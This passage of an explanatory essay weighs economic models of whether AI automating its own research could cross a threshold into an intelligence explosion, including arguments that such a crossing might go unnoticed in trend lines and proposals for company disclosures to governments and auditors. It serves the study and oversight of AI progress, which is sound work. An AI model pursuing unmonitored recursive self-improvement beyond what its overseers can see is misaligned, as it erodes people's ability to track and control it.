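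In the second version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. Adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

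If the elasticity is 2.58 and AI does all the research, progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, which is the familiar condition r > 1. If the elasticity is near zero, progress accelerates only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have started the acceleration without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

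The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third as large as training compute at every company and in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. They acknowledge that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first version's estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different calculation, the elasticity fell from above 1 to 0.89, although they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

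AI might loosen the bottleneck. If a company can predict results at full scale from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for acceleration, but AI that kept getting better at such predictions would change it.

### The case that acceleration is near

Chan, Winter and colleagues expect a faster acceleration, though they worry about the results. Their paper on an intelligence explosion, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argues that AI could overcome diminishing returns, limited compute, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. They agree that the loop hasn't reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

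Their case rests partly on the size of the workforce AI could supply. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If AI reached expert level at the same running cost, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

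How much that would help depends on how easily research labour can substitute for compute, which Whitfill and Wu leave unresolved. Suppose research labour grows 10,000-fold while experimental compute stays fixed. With the same spending shares as before, research effort wouldn't rise at all if the elasticity of substitution between them is zero, but it would rise about 22-fold if the elasticity is 1 and about 1,700-fold if it is 2.58. The estimate of 20 million researchers also uses all of OpenAI's inference compute, which would leave none for customers.

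The other part of the case is that r is between 1.2 and 1.9. An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only when θ is 1, and the reported uplift implies a θ of 0.56 at most. The most favourable values, a θ of 0.56 and an r of 1.89 (the highest central estimate), give a product of 1.06, which would put the loop just past the threshold of 1. The r of 1.89 comes from measuring research effort by the number of people who have published papers in the field, and the θ of 0.56 depends on the staff's reported uplift being accurate and applying to all research inputs. With the same r and a θ of 0.19, the product is 0.36.

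The optimistic case therefore depends on θ rising a lot as AI takes over more of the work. This is plausible because the last tasks to be automated raise output the most. Cunningham and colleagues also think each step in capability now adds more to research than earlier steps did, citing a much larger gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But nobody has the repeated measurements needed to show how fast θ is rising or when it might be high enough for the optimistic case to hold.

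### The case from rising costs

El Louadi (2025), a sceptic, argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that if AI were improving itself, each further improvement should take less human effort and computing. He finds that it takes more. By his figures, yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He concludes that this refutes the core mechanism of an intelligence explosion.

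The test scores are poor evidence of a slowdown because gains on any single benchmark shrink as models approach 100%. The ECI, which corrects for this, rose faster after April 2024 than before.

Rising costs are better evidence, but they don't imply that there is no loop. Whenever β is positive, total research effort has to keep rising to sustain the same rate of progress, and this is true even during an intelligence explosion. The quantity that would fall is the outside input, L, needed for a given growth rate:

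$$L = \left(g_A\, A^{\beta - \lambda\theta}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Below the threshold, the exponent on A is positive, so L has to rise however much AI contributes. Above the threshold, the company needs less outside input for any given pace but may well spend more to go faster, so total spending can rise in either case.

El Louadi's second argument is that progress shows no sudden bend. He plots a smooth line that he labels as the observed trajectory of models' prediction errors. But he calculated that line by feeding the growth of training compute into a scaling law published in 2020, so better algorithms couldn't have made it bend.

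His evidence does support the narrower claim that, up to November 2025, AI progress depended on rapidly growing human and computing inputs, and that attempts at repeated self-improvement usually levelled off after one or two rounds. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration also puts the loop below the threshold, but neither result shows that it will stay there.

### How a crossing could go unnoticed

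The optimistic and sceptical arguments both rely on signs of the loop in the pace of progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why this approach may not work. His model has nearly the same threshold as Cunningham and colleagues', expressed as a reproduction number like that of an epidemic, which is rθ in the notation used here. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models if rθ is above 1, and its effect dies out if rθ is below 1.

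More money or chips can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress isn't evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold. A loop that has only just crossed it also grows very slowly. If a small improvement puts efficiency slightly ahead of its old path, the lead grows at a yearly rate of about

$$\frac{\beta g_A\,(r\theta - 1)}{1 + \beta g_A\, r\theta\, \tau}$$

where τ is the time it takes for an improvement to return as a better research tool. Suppose that β is 0.5, efficiency triples every year and τ is six months. If rθ is 1.1, the lead takes about 16 years to double. If rθ is 2, it takes about two years (the formula is accurate only near the threshold, so this figure comes from solving the full equation). A company could therefore cross the threshold without any visible change in its trend line.

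Burtsev also finds that measuring one company at a time can miss the feedback loop. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Anthropic's or OpenAI's internal figures could therefore fall below the threshold while the industry as a whole exceeded it.

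The number can also drop back below 1 after crossing it, because β rises as researchers use up the improvements available within one approach to AI.

### What companies could release

The trend line may not show a crossing, so the alternative is to measure the terms in the condition directly. Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could publish for this purpose, and the table groups the main requests.

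| Quantity | What companies could release |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | Training compute of models since 2024, including compute used after pretraining |
| Growth of research effort | Yearly research spending, with a price index for its inputs; staff numbers by role and seniority; compute for experiments and for AI labour, by area of research |
| Response of capability to efficiency | Efficiency measured at several scales of training |
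| Response of research effort to capability | Trials that give some teams a more capable model; the share of technical advances that AI produced |
| Substitution between labour and compute | Experiments that randomly vary how much of each a team receives |
| Role of data | Spending on training data |

The first request matters most for both calibrations, because efficiency growth affects Cunningham and colleagues' threshold more than any other input and accounts for most of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulation. The request is also among the easiest to meet, because companies already know how much compute they used. Tadepalli would also ask for data on the growth of inference efficiency in the leading models, since the best existing estimate covers only open-weight models.

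Randomised experiments on labour and compute would be expensive, though Cunningham and colleagues suggest making them cheaper by using AI labour in place of human labour. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both would be cheaper still. Suppose a manager expects 10% more progress from doubling either one alone but 80% more from doubling both. The two separate gains would compound to only 21%, so this manager believes that labour and compute are complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. The answers would be opinions, with the same weaknesses as surveys about uplift, but nothing better is available at present.

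Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider making such reporting compulsory and standardised, with the data going to governments and outside auditors. The reports would include the breakdown of research spending and the fraction of research contributions that comes from AI.

Anthropic has something close to the task list that Tadepalli lacked. Its automation index divides the company's model research into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has taken over the work. Anthropic has published only the totals. With ratings for each category from several dates, Tadepalli could calculate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking instead of inferring it from the length of METR's tasks.
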